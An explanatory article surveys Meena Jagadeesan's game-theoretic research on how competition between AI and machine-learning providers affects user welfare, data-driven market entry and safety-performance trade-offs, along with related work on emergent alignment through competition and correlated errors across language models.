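# Meena Jagadeesan's research on how market competition shapes AI safety and alignment

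## What the research asks and how it goes about it

Meena Jagadeesan is a computer scientist who builds economic models of markets in which several companies offer machine learning systems to the same users. The University of Pennsylvania's *Our Faculty* page lists her as an assistant professor of computer and information science. She wrote most of the relevant papers during her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where the machine learning researchers Michael I. Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt advised her. Her dissertation, *Steering Machine Learning Ecosystems of Interacting Agents*, is dated May 2025. Nika Haghtalab, a Berkeley computer scientist, wrote two of the three main papers with her.

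Jagadeesan's papers examine whether competition between model providers (companies that train predictors or language models and compete for users) makes AI serve users better and more safely when users can switch providers. The answers are mostly discouraging. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022) prove in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* that competition between two platforms can leave users with less than the best service available to them. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) describe markets in which better models lower accuracy, measured across all users. The findings are more encouraging for newcomers in *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024), which shows how stricter safety demands on a large company can let a smaller one enter the market with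 much less data.

Jagadeesan set out her aims in her entry in Gkatzelis and Hartline's *SIGecom Job Market Candidate Profiles 2025* (2024), a collection of research statements by people seeking faculty posts. She treats models, humans and companies as self-interested agents, and traces clickbait, safety violations and market concentration to how they interact. Her stated goal is "ML ecosystems operating as well-functioning markets". In the abstract of a February 2025 talk, on the page for the University of Pennsylvania's *ASSET Seminar*, she also argues that researchers who analyze one model in isolation miss trends that appear only across the whole market.

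### The textbook benchmark and Nash equilibrium

Economists' standard picture of how competition helps buyers goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Two firms supply an identical product at the same cost per unit, and buyers choose whichever firm charges less. In an example from Macmillan's microeconomics textbook, two stores sell the same games console, which costs each store $150.

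In a hypothetical market with 100 buyers, if both stores charge $170, each sells 50 consoles and makes a profit of $1,000. If one store drops its price to $169, it sells all 100 and makes $1,900. Its rival then has a reason to charge even less. Competition between just two firms is enough to push the price down to $150, the lowest either could sustain. The undercutting stops there because a store that raises its price loses all its buyers, and a store that lowers its price loses money on every sale.

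When both stores charge $150, they are in a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no participant can gain by changing only their own. To check for one, we take each participant in turn and look for a better move while holding everyone else's choice fixed. Both stores would earn more if they both charged $170, but that isn't an equilibrium because a store could then gain by changing only its own price.

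An equilibrium in this sense need not be good for anyone. The console buyers do well because of their market's particular rules, and a small change to those rules can make them worse off. Suppose two users are choosing between recommendation platforms, and each platform improves as it learns from more users. Platform A is worth 5 points to a user who is alone on it and 8 to each of two users who share it. Platform B is worth 6 points to a lone user and 10 to each of two. If both users start on A, each gets 8 points and would get only 6 by moving to B alone, so both stay. Both being on B is also an equilibrium and would give each of them 10 points, but neither user can bring it about alone.

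In each of Jagadeesan's models, providers choose what to offer and users respond by choosing a provider. In the 2022 and 2023 papers, the providers' choices must also form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no provider could win more users by changing its algorithm. The 2024 paper drops this requirement. Each provider instead solves its own training problem, and Jagadeesan and her coauthors calculate how much data a newcomer would need.

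### Why learning systems may not follow the benchmark

A recommender learns from its users, whereas a console works the same however many people buy it. In the 2022 paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues point out that a large user base therefore gives a platform an edge even when the platform does not fully cater to those users. They connect this to two 2019 policy reports, by the Stigler Committee and by Crémer and colleagues, which suggested that accumulating data can tip a market towards one dominant company.

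Users also differ, so a predictor is right for some and wrong for others, and people can take each request to whichever provider handles it best. A single provider's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well the market serves everyone. For example, if two predictors are each right for 80 users in 100 and fail on the same people, 20 users can't get a correct answer from either. If their failures don't overlap, every user can get a correct answer from at least one of them.

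Making a model safer can make it perform worse. In the 2024 paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a purpose. Fine-tuning a model to follow users' intent more closely can worsen its performance, for instance by making it hedge too much. The researchers also assume that regulators and the public watch large companies more closely than small ones, so large companies have to give up more performance for safety. Their result on market entry depends heavily on this assumption about politics and public opinion.

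None of the three papers includes prices in its models. Providers compete on the quality of what they offer, so users can be harmed by worse service but not by overcharging. The models also leave out anything users might gain from price competition.

Before Jagadeesan's work, Omer Ben-Porat and Moshe Tennenholtz had already treated prediction as the product companies compete over, in papers from 2017 and 2019, and her 2023 paper with colleagues builds on their model. In that model, each user has an accuracy target and picks at random among the providers that meet it. Suppose one predictor would meet the target for 60 users in 100, another would meet it for the remaining 40, and a rival already serves the 60. A company that copies the rival wins 30 users, half of the 60, but it would win 40 by offering the less accurate predictor. So empirical risk minimization, the usual practice of picking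 the predictor with the lowest average error on the training data, is not always the best way to win users. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz showed this and designed algorithms that compute a company's best response to its rivals. Jagadeesan and her co-authors changed how users choose and asked how the competition affects them. *Markets for Models* (2025), an economics paper on firms that sell predictions, places both sets of papers in the same line of research.

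### What the papers measure, and what "alignment" means in them

The three papers measure "better for users" differently. The 2022 paper uses the user quality level, which is the utility users receive once platforms have chosen algorithms and users have chosen platforms. The 2023 paper uses equilibrium social loss, the average error users suffer after each has chosen a provider at equilibrium. A lower loss means higher social welfare. The 2024 paper uses the market-entry threshold, the fewest data points a new company (the entrant) needs to match the performance of the company already in the market (the incumbent) while staying within its own safety threshold. A safety threshold is the largest safety violation a company can commit before its reputation suffers.

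| Paper | What a provider chooses | What a provider is after | Outcome measured | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2022 | A learning algorithm | Number of users | User quality level | Proof |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023 | A predictor | Market share | Equilibrium social loss | Proof and simulation |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2024 | How to balance performance and safety in training | Best performance within its safety threshold | Market-entry threshold | Scaling theory |

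These measures don't always change together. A low market-entry threshold, for example, means that a new company can get in, but users may or may not gain from its arrival. The 2022 and 2023 papers cast doubt on the assumption that more competition leaves users better served.

In the 2022 paper, "alignment" means how closely the outcome of competition matches the best outcome users could get, whereas in AI safety it usually means making one AI system follow human intent. A market of simple music recommenders can therefore be badly aligned in the 2022 paper's sense even if no recommender pursues a goal of its own. The 2024 paper's use of the word is closer to the usual one, since a company's model can be more or less aligned with safety objectives.

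*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), by other researchers, combines the two meanings. It considers models whose makers' incentives differ from the user's, and gives conditions under which a user who consults several of them can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This result probably differs from the 2022 paper's in large part because each user in Jagadeesan's duopoly picks one platform and stays with it for the whole learning task.

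### Related work

The publication list on Jagadeesan's website includes a group of papers about competition on a platform, where content creators compete to have a recommender system show their work. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2023), with Nikhil Garg and Steinhardt, analyzes how the system's learned representations of users and content shape what creators make. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), with Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier, studies platforms that optimize for engagement. *Performative Power* (2022), with Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner, is about how to measure a platform's power over its users. These papers all bear on whether platforms serve users, but they mostly leave out competition between platforms.

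The clearest continuation of the work on rivalry between providers is a new version of the entry paper, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in October 2025 as Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt's *Safety versus performance* (2025). It makes the same central claim about scrutiny and data. Other recent theory papers study different participants. *Flattening Supply Chains* (2025) models a supplier whose pricing helps determine whether consumers use an intermediary or bypass it. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) models a single designer who combines the outputs of several language models, with no competition for users. Political economists are also studying the safety half of the question. UChicago Harris (2026) reports a working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn on whether market structure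 leads AI developers to favor speed or safety.

### What proof, simulation and scaling theory can establish

A proof establishes what follows from a set of assumptions, but not whether those assumptions fit a real market. Some of Jagadeesan's theorems cover every equilibrium of a model, while others show only that a market with some bad property exists. One such example is enough to refute a general rule such as "better models always leave users better off", but it doesn't show how often the bad case occurs.

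Simulation can help check whether a result depends on the simplifications that made the algebra possible. In the 2023 paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues first derive formulas for providers that can choose any predictor they like. They then restrict the providers to simpler, linear predictors and simulate the competition on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images. The inputs come from five image-recognition networks of varying quality. If the effect also appears in the simulation, it does not depend on the theorem's exact conditions. But the simulated "users" are images assigned to providers by a formula, so the simulation does not observe real customers switching providers.

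Training many large language models to see how a market responds would cost far too much, so the 2024 paper uses linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of input features to the data, as a stand-in. Regression theory can reproduce the power law that language models follow, in which error falls in proportion to the amount of data raised to some negative power. The size of that power is the scaling exponent, which the paper takes from published measurements of language models. The language-model figures in the paper imply an exponent of roughly 0.34, which means that ten times as much data multiplies the error by about 0.46.

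However, the borrowed measurements come from models trained towards one objective, while the entry paper is about companies that must balance two. In their slides on *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt leave it to future work to compare the two-objective formulas with the behavior of actual language models.

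## Proofs about two platforms competing for users and their data

In the 2022 paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2023, Jagadeesan and colleagues replace Bertrand's identical consoles with recommenders that improve as people use them. Their proofs show how far users' service can fall short of the best, and why.

### Bandit algorithms and the order of play

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards are uncertain. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), and researchers call each option an arm. On a music service, the arms could be genres and the reward could be how much the listener enjoys the song. The algorithm has to balance playing the genre that has done best so far against exploring others that may be better. Exploring gives the listener less enjoyable songs on average at first, but the platform learns from it and can recommend better songs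 later.

The model has two platforms and N users who all share the same tastes, so whatever a platform learns from one user helps it serve the rest. Play runs as follows:

1. Each platform commits to a bandit algorithm.
2. The users see both algorithms, and each chooses one platform for the whole learning task.
3. In every round, each platform recommends an arm to each of its users, observes the payoffs and updates its estimates for the next round.

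A user's utility is their total expected payoff, in which later rounds may count for less. A platform's utility is its number of users. Users' choices often have more than one possible equilibrium, so Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that each platform expects the fewest users it could get in any of them.

The central quantity is R_A(n), the utility each user receives when n users share a platform running algorithm A. The proofs for separate data assume that R_A(n) either rises with n or stays flat, so extra data never hurts. This isn't true of every algorithm, but the researchers prove it for a few simple setups, including one with two users and Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that picks each arm with probability equal to the chance that it is the best one.

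Two benchmarks follow from R_A(n). The single-user optimum is the most any algorithm can give a user who is alone on a platform. The N-user optimum is the most any algorithm can give each user when all N share a platform.

### One user, then many users with separate data

With one user, the result matches Bertrand's. If neither platform offers the single-user optimum, the platform without the user can win them by offering it, so the user gets the best available utility at every equilibrium.

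This argument fails with more users. As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 100 users, and the best algorithm is worth 0.6 to a lone user and 0.9 to each user when all 100 share it. A mediocre algorithm is worth 0.65 to each user when all 100 share it. Both platforms run the mediocre algorithm, and everyone is on platform 1.

Even if platform 2 switched to the best algorithm, a user who left platform 1 alone would get 0.6 instead of 0.65. No user therefore leaves alone. All 100 users would get 0.9 if they moved together, but platform 2 can't rely on them doing so. Neither platform gains by changing its algorithm, so the market is at a Nash equilibrium with a user quality level of 0.65.

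The same reasoning works for any level from 0.6 to 0.9, as long as some algorithm delivers that level to a full user base. Levels below 0.6 can't be equilibria. If both platforms' algorithms were worth only 0.55 to a full user base, the empty platform could switch to the best algorithm and offer its first user 0.6. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in general that every level between the single-user optimum and the N-user optimum occurs at some equilibrium, and that no equilibrium falls outside that range.

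The proof depends on all the users ending up on one platform. Suppose instead that 60 users chose platform 1, 40 chose platform 2, and nobody wanted to move. A user who moved from platform 1 to platform 2 would bring platform 2 to 41 users, so platform 2 with 41 users must be no better for users than platform 1 with 60. Likewise, platform 1 with 61 users must be no better than platform 2 with 40. But if extra data helps, platform 1 is better with 61 users than with 60. Platform 2 must then be better with 40 users than with 41, which contradicts the assumption that extra data never hurts.

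How much users can lose depends on how patient they are. If they care only about the first recommendation, other people's data arrives too late to help them, so the two benchmarks are equal and competition gives users the best available outcome. The range between the benchmarks is widest for patient users, who can gain the most from a platform that learns well.

### Why a later entrant fails

Now suppose platform 1 opens first and all 100 users join it. When platform 2 arrives, the first user to try it would be alone there. The entrant therefore wins users only if its algorithm is worth more to a lone user than the incumbent's is to a full user base:

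R_entrant(1) > R_incumbent(N)

In the example, the left side can't exceed 0.6, so an incumbent whose algorithm is worth at least 0.6 to a full user base is safe, even if the entrant's algorithm would be better whenever the two platforms had the same number of users. The entrant is at a further disadvantage if the incumbent has collected data before the entrant arrives.

Jagadeesan and colleagues present this as an informal consequence of their theorems. An incumbent might keep quality above 0.6 to protect its reputation, or let it fall towards 0.6 if it earns money by recommending advertisements. The model has no prices, so the entrant cannot pay its first users to accept worse recommendations, as a well-funded company might. The 2024 paper studies a different obstacle to entry, which safety demands on the incumbent can lower.

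### Free-riding when platforms share data

One of the 2019 policy reports, by Crémer and colleagues, discusses shared access to data as a remedy for market dominance. If the two platforms pooled everything they learned, a user could leave the mediocre platform without losing the benefit of other people's data. One might then expect competition to deliver the full 0.9.

It may not, because users who explore give up some immediate value, while everyone benefits from the results. In a simplified case with ten users and two rounds, a familiar genre is worth 0.6 a round. A new genre is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and one listen by any user reveals which. A user who tries it in the first round gets 0.5 on average, 0.1 less than from the familiar genre. The second round is then worth 0.8 on average, because the platforms play the new genre if it is good and the familiar one if it isn't. A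 lone user should try the new genre, since that gives an average total of 1.3 instead of 1.2.

For ten users, the best plan is to play each of them the new genre in the first round with a probability of about 28%. At least one user then almost always hears it, and each user gets about 1.36 on average. But a user who moves to a rival that never opens with the new genre gets 1.39, because the other nine will probably find out anyway whether the genre is good. To keep its users, a platform has to explore less, until the probability falls to about 7%. At that point no user gains by moving, and each gets only 1.3.

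Jagadeesan and colleagues show that when both platforms run the same algorithm, the equilibria match those of a game in which each user picks an algorithm directly. The economists Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris analyzed a very similar game, called strategic experimentation, in 1999 and 2000. The 2022 paper uses their results to construct markets with one safe arm and one risky arm where users always fall short of the N-user optimum. These examples show that data sharing can fail, but not how often it does. Users still get at least the single-user optimum, provided that other people's data never hurts them.

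Whether sharing data helps users therefore depends on which equilibrium the market would otherwise have reached. In one of the constructed markets, where users weigh all rounds equally, sharing leaves users strictly better off than in the worst equilibrium with separate data and strictly worse off than in the best one. Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that regulators would do better to keep data separate and steer the market to its best equilibrium. But they don't work out how a regulator could do that, which makes the comparison less useful as policy advice.

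### How much depends on the assumptions

Considering only two platforms probably matters little when they don't share data, because an empty platform can offer its first user at most 0.6, no matter how many empty platforms there are.

The ban on switching during learning could matter more. The researchers argue informally that letting users switch every round would leave the equilibria unchanged when data is shared. They leave the question open for separate data, because it is unclear what a switching user would know. Real users can try a new service for a week or use two at once, which would give an entrant some data. They also have different tastes, so an entrant might start with a group that the incumbent serves badly.

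The guarantee of at least 0.6 also depends on the theorems excluding equilibria in which users choose platforms at random. Suppose both platforms run the mediocre algorithm, and it is worth 0.5 to each user when half of them share it. If every user picks a platform by tossing a coin, each gets about 0.5, which is less than the best algorithm would give a lone user. Neither platform has a reason to improve, because in its worst case every user would still join the rival. According to an appendix to the paper, including such equilibria could leave users well below the single-user optimum.

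### Competition among differently misaligned providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition*, which Natalie Collina and four co-authors revised in February 2026, gives a more hopeful result. In its setting, each provider tries to influence what a single user does, such as which drug a doctor prescribes, rather than to attract users. Each provider commits to a model, and the user works out how best to use the models available.

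The main condition is that the providers' biases roughly cancel out. Suppose several drug companies each offer a diagnostic model that favors good treatment but also favors the company's own drugs. No model is well aligned with the doctor, but an average of the companies' goals might be. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w_i, adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w_1·U_1 + … + w_k·U_k + c − u| ≤ ε

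for every action and every state of the world, where U_i is provider i's utility, u is the user's, and both run from 0 to 1. The user then loses at most 2ε compared with having one perfectly aligned provider. If ε is 0.05, for example, the loss is at most 0.1.

Suppose the user is doing worse than this at equilibrium. Any provider could then win the user by offering the model that an aligned provider would offer. None of them does, so each provider's utility must be at least as high under the current outcome as under the aligned one, and so must the weighted average of their utilities. That average is within ε of the user's own utility, so the user can't lose more than 2ε relative to the aligned outcome.

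This version applies to a user who evaluates the models and then picks one. A user who consults every provider gets the same guarantee if an aligned provider could lead them to the action that is best given everyone's information.

The providers must also take account of each other. In a counterexample, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense attorney whose utilities add up exactly to the judge's own. If each plans as though the other didn't exist, the judge's average utility is 5/3, compared with 2 under full information.

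Collina and her co-authors tested whether biases cancel in practice. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios from a dataset called ETHICS, then score them again with 100 rephrasings of the prompt to imitate imperfectly aligned providers. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single rephrasing. The reduction was about 71% in a test against real people's film ratings. A simple average did worse than the best single model on the films, so the improvement there depended on the weights.

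These tests check the condition without simulating competition, and the ETHICS providers were variations on the prompt they were meant to match. Simulations of the competition used three small markets with five or six providers. The user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and usually gained a lot when a second provider was added to the first.

### Many users and personalized models

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the model to many users with different goals. If providers can offer each user a different AI model, a similar guarantee holds for every user. Each provider's utility must split into parts, one for each user, and each user's utility must be close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern that user. Only some of the providers need to meet these conditions.

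If each provider has to offer everyone the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two providers know which of 100 answers is right and two users don't. A user gets 0.9 for choosing the right answer and 0.05 for declining to choose. A blind guess is worth only 0.009 on average, so an uninformed user declines. Each provider favors a different user, and gets 0.25 if that user answers correctly and 0.75 if the other user declines. Because both users see the same model, a provider can't inform one without informing the other. It therefore gets 0.25 if the users learn the answer and 0.75 if they don't, so both providers withhold the answer and each user gets 0.05.

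A stronger condition can restore the guarantee for users of public models. It requires each provider's utility to be close to a weighted combination of the users' utilities, and one model to be best for every user, such as a model that reveals everything its provider knows. Even then, adding a new user can remove the guarantee for existing users, which doesn't happen with personalized models.

Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions with answers from people and language models. They treated demographic groups as users and the language models as providers. The condition for personalized models fit the data better as the number of models grew, though some groups, such as very conservative respondents, remained harder to match.

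The error was about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition. The guarantee for public models also multiplies that error by a factor that depends on how well the providers cover each group. With one provider, the factor for the worst-covered group ranged from about 7 to more than 10,000, and at the upper end the guarantee is practically useless. Adding one or two providers reduced the factor by orders of magnitude. But the theorems require a limit on the worst error, and the researchers measured the average.

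### Why the conclusions differ

The guarantee in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* holds even for a user who picks only one model, as users do in the 2022 duopoly, so the freedom to consult several models doesn't explain the better result. The providers' goals don't explain it either. A platform that only wants users should be easier to discipline than a provider with a stake in what users do, and the duopoly does deliver the best result when there is only one user.

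How providers get their information matters most. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, all providers hold the same information from the start, so any of them can make a lone user the best possible offer. Under that assumption, an empty platform in the music example could offer 0.9 immediately, and the mediocre incumbent would lose all its users. In the 2022 model, a platform can't offer 0.9 until it has the users. Pooling the data removes that obstacle, but users still bear the burden of exploration, so they still free-ride. That problem doesn't arise in Collina's models because the providers have nothing left to explore.

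The 2026 extension brings the two lines of work closer by allowing providers to have different information. It then guarantees only what an aligned provider could achieve with the information that all the providers meeting the condition have in common. If an incumbent has learned a great deal from its users and its rivals have learned nothing, that common information may be little more than what a newcomer starts with. The guarantee would then be close to the 2022 paper's lower limit, the service a platform can give without anyone else's data.

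## Proofs and simulations in which better models serve users worse

In the 2022 duopoly, a new platform struggles because it has no data. In the 2023 NeurIPS paper, Jagadeesan and colleagues remove that obstacle by letting every provider train the same predictors on the same data. Users can go to whichever provider suits them. The paper shows that better models can still leave more users with wrong answers.

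### Three providers and a 60/40 split

Each user has an input, such as a photo, and providers try to predict its correct label. They see only a representation of the input, meaning the features their models can use. Each provider chooses a predictor to win as many users as it can. Users go to a provider that predicts their label correctly, and choose at random if several do or none does.

Suppose that out of 100 users, 60 have label 1 and 40 have label 0, and the representation makes them all look alike. A single provider would do best to answer 1 for everyone. It would be wrong for 40 of them, so the Bayes risk is 0.4.

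With three providers, there is an equilibrium in which two answer 1 and the third answers 0. The first two get 30 users each and the third gets 40. If one of the first two switched to 0, it would split the 40 users with the third and get only 20. If the third switched to 1, all three would split the users evenly and it would get about 33 instead of 40. No provider gains by switching. Every user can find a correct answer, so the equilibrium social loss is 0.

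Now suppose a better representation separates the users into two groups of 50. In the first group, 30 users have label 0 and 20 have label 1. In the second, 10 have label 0 and 40 have label 1. A single provider would misclassify 20 users in the first group and 10 in the second, so the Bayes risk falls to 0.3.

The first group is still split 60/40, so the three providers still offer both answers there. In the second group, a provider that answered 0 would win only the 10 users with label 0. If it answers 1 like the others, it gets a third of all 50 users, or about 17, including some who get a wrong answer because no provider offers them the right one. All three providers therefore answer 1, the 10 users with label 0 are all served incorrectly, and the social loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

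### The general formula

For two labels, let α(x) be the share of users with representation x who have the rarer label. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that with m equally reputable providers, free to choose any predictor,

equilibrium social loss = average of α(x) · 1[α(x) < 1/m]

where the last term is 1 if α(x) is below 1/m and 0 otherwise.

The proof treats each representation as a separate small market, because a provider can change its answer for one without affecting the others. If every provider gives the more common label, each gets 1/m of the users. A provider that switches to the rarer label gets α(x) instead, so it gains users by switching only if α(x) is above 1/m. In that case, some provider always offers the rarer label, and every user can get a correct prediction. If α(x) is below 1/m, all the providers give the more common label, and users with the rarer label get a wrong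 prediction. At exactly 1/m, either can happen.

The table applies the formula to a market with one representation.

| Share with the rarer label (also the Bayes risk) | Loss, 2 providers | Loss, 3 providers | Loss, 5 providers | Loss, 10 providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

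With three providers, improving the representation so that α(x) falls from 0.40 to 0.30 raises the loss from 0 to 0.30, because α(x) crosses the threshold. Further improvement lowers the loss again, and a perfect representation would leave no errors.

This effect never occurs with two equal providers. Their threshold is 1/2, and the rarer label can't belong to more than half the users, so they have no reason to differ. The loss then equals the Bayes risk, which falls whenever the representation improves. Adding providers lowers the threshold, so in this formula more competitors never make users worse off.

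The loss also never exceeds the Bayes risk, because the Bayes risk averages α(x) over all users and the formula leaves some of them out. In the 60/40 example, competing providers fail 10 users after the improvement, but a single provider with the same representation would fail 30, so the result doesn't show that competition is worse than a monopoly. Competition had benefited users by giving them a variety of answers, and better models reduce that benefit.

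This makes the paper easier to reconcile with *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), which proposes a way to train classifiers for market share and reports that it benefits both consumers and providers. Training for market share can help users at any given level of model quality, even if it helps them less as models improve.

### Unequal reputations and more labels

Two providers are enough to produce the effect if one is better known. Suppose users who see no difference in accuracy choose the larger provider 80% of the time and the smaller one 20% of the time, and 25% of users have the rarer label. If both providers make the same predictions, the smaller one gets 20% of the market. If their predictions differ, it gets at least 25%, leaving the larger one with at most 75%. The smaller provider therefore gains by differing from the larger one, which gains by copying it, so no fixed pair of predictions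 is stable, and at equilibrium both choose at random.

If w is the smaller provider's reputation (here 0.2), the threshold becomes w. Above it, the expected loss for a representation is

(α(x) − w) · (1 − w − α(x)) / (1 − 2w)²

and below it, the loss is α(x), as before. In the example, the loss is about 0.08. If a better representation cuts the rarer label's share to 15%, both providers give the common answer and the loss rises to 0.15. The loss still never exceeds the Bayes risk. But the effect is less robust here: Jagadeesan and colleagues found it when they varied α(x) directly, but not when they reduced the noise in the representation or added features to it.

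With more than two labels, Jagadeesan and her coauthors prove upper and lower bounds on the loss instead of an exact formula. If there are m providers and more than 1/m of users have a given label, at least one provider offers it. No provider offers a label that is rare enough. For example, if five providers face users split 56/22/22 among three labels, every user can get a correct answer. If a better representation makes the split 82/9/9, all five providers give the most common label, and 18 users in 100 can't get a correct answer.

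### The simulations

In the simulations, providers use linear predictors, which weigh up the features and add them together, and users no longer always spot the best provider. A user chooses provider j with probability proportional to

exp(−loss_j / c)

where c sets how noisy the choice is. In simulations on artificial data, c is 0.3. A user who faces one confident right answer and two confident wrong ones then picks the right one about 93% of the time. Better representations again raised the loss in some cases, whether the improvement came from lowering α(x), reducing noise or adding features.

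Jagadeesan and colleagues ran a test on real images from CIFAR-10, with c set to 0.1. They took representations from five networks pretrained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet34 and ResNet50. Three, four, five, six or eight providers then took turns adjusting their linear predictors to gain market share, until their shares almost stopped changing.

In the two-label version, six kinds of image (such as airplanes, birds and trucks) formed one class, and cats, deer, dogs and frogs formed the other. The researchers ran 20 trials each for three and four providers, and 8 trials each for the larger markets. The ten-label version used CIFAR-10's original categories, with 40 trials each for three and four providers and 8 for the rest. These are the reversals they report:

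| Labels | Providers | Network with lower Bayes risk | Network with lower social loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | ResNet50 | AlexNet |
| 10 | 3 | AlexNet | VGG16 |
| 10 | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | VGG16 | ResNet18 |

The pattern depends on the number of providers. With two labels and three or four providers, ResNet50 served users better than AlexNet, as expected from its lower Bayes risk.

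The paper's main text gives the number of images as 50,000, but an appendix describes using the first 10,000. An earlier draft used 10,000 images with 8 and 12 providers, so the appendix description is probably left over from that draft.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers trained and tested on the same images. They did this because their theory is about a known population of users, not how well a predictor handles new users. But AlexNet and VGG16 supply 4,096 features per image and ResNet18 only 512, and extra features make it easier to fit the training images. A lower Bayes risk in these simulations may therefore partly reflect the number of features, and doesn't necessarily mean that a network would do better on new images. The simulations show that the effect still occurs with linear predictors and noisy choices, but they are weaker evidence about what happens when companies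 adopt better models.

### Whether users can find the right provider

The benefit of variety depends on users finding the provider that is right for them. They can't do this by checking predictions against the correct label, because if they knew the label, they wouldn't need a prediction. Jagadeesan and colleagues reply that users can try several providers and get a rough idea of which works best for them. This seems reasonable for music, where people know what they enjoy, but less so for medical advice.

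The assumption about how users choose matters a great deal. Suppose the three providers in the 60/40 example make the same predictions as before, but users choose among them at random. The average error would be about 0.47 with the useless representation and 0.33 with the better one, so the improvement would help users. With the useless representation, users would also be worse off than with a single provider, whose error rate would be 0.4.

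Evidence from language models suggests that choosing well is hard. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested routers, programs that read a question and decide which model should answer it. On a mix of standard tests, the best of 15 models was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 96.7% of the time. Four routers closed almost none of that 4.4-point gap, and one of them sent every question to the best overall model. But the routers had to choose before seeing any answers, so a person who can compare answers or run a model's code has an easier task.

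People may also learn which provider is best on average without learning which is best for a particular request. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who chose among language models for factual questions and updated their preferences after each right or wrong answer. In one run, the most accurate model ended up with 57.8% of the questions, about twice the share it would have had if usage were proportional to benchmark scores. The users had a single set of preferences for all questions, so they couldn't learn to use different models for different questions. If real users behave like this, a provider gains little by serving people whom its rivals fail, and providers have less reason to differ.

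### Shared representations and generative models

The other main assumption is that all providers use the same representations, so an improvement reaches all of them at once. Jagadeesan and colleagues have in mind companies that fine-tune the same pretrained model in different ways. That describes many businesses built on a common model, but not the largest AI companies, which train their own models. The researchers leave the case where representations differ to future work.

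In *Market Games for Generative Models*, Wei, Shi and Zhang (2026) study a market in which platforms choose from a pool of models made by other companies, and users choose among the platforms. One example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Model 1 is worth 0.90 to the first group and 0.35 to the second, while model 2 is worth 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, each group uses the one it prefers, and average welfare is 0.85.

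A third model then becomes available and both platforms adopt it, which lowers welfare to 0.84. The platform that had been serving the second group earned 0.40 before the change (half the users, at 0.80 each) and earns 0.42 after it, when it shares the whole market with its rival. As in the 2023 paper, a platform gives up a group that only it was serving well because an equal share of all users earns it more.

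The drop is small, and the example shows only that such a drop is possible. Wei and colleagues also ran experiments with six groups of simulated users and five versions of an image generator, each fine-tuned on different kinds of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a model that closely resembled the market leader made the platforms more alike. Adding platforms raised welfare, though never to the best achievable level. That fits the 2023 formula, in which serving a minority becomes more worthwhile as the number of providers grows.

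### Whether more accurate language models fail together

The 2023 paper also offers an explanation for algorithmic monoculture, in which many companies' systems make the same mistakes. Earlier work assumed that companies shared an algorithm or its components. In the 2023 model, companies can build different systems, but better representations give them a reason to build similar ones.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even after controlling for whether they came from the same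 company.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern for language models that judge which of two responses is better. On one test, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, compared with 0.07 between leading models and openly downloadable ones. On a second test, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the open ones, and only some of the leading models shared more errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters.

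Some of this agreement may only reflect that some questions are harder than others. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the same two leaderboards, adjusting for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank a lot, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will look hard, and the adjustment will hide the excess agreement it is meant to measure. They conclude that they can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

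For users, the important number is how often every model fails at once. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of models can't determine this number, and measures it directly. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics test. That is only 17 questions, so the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

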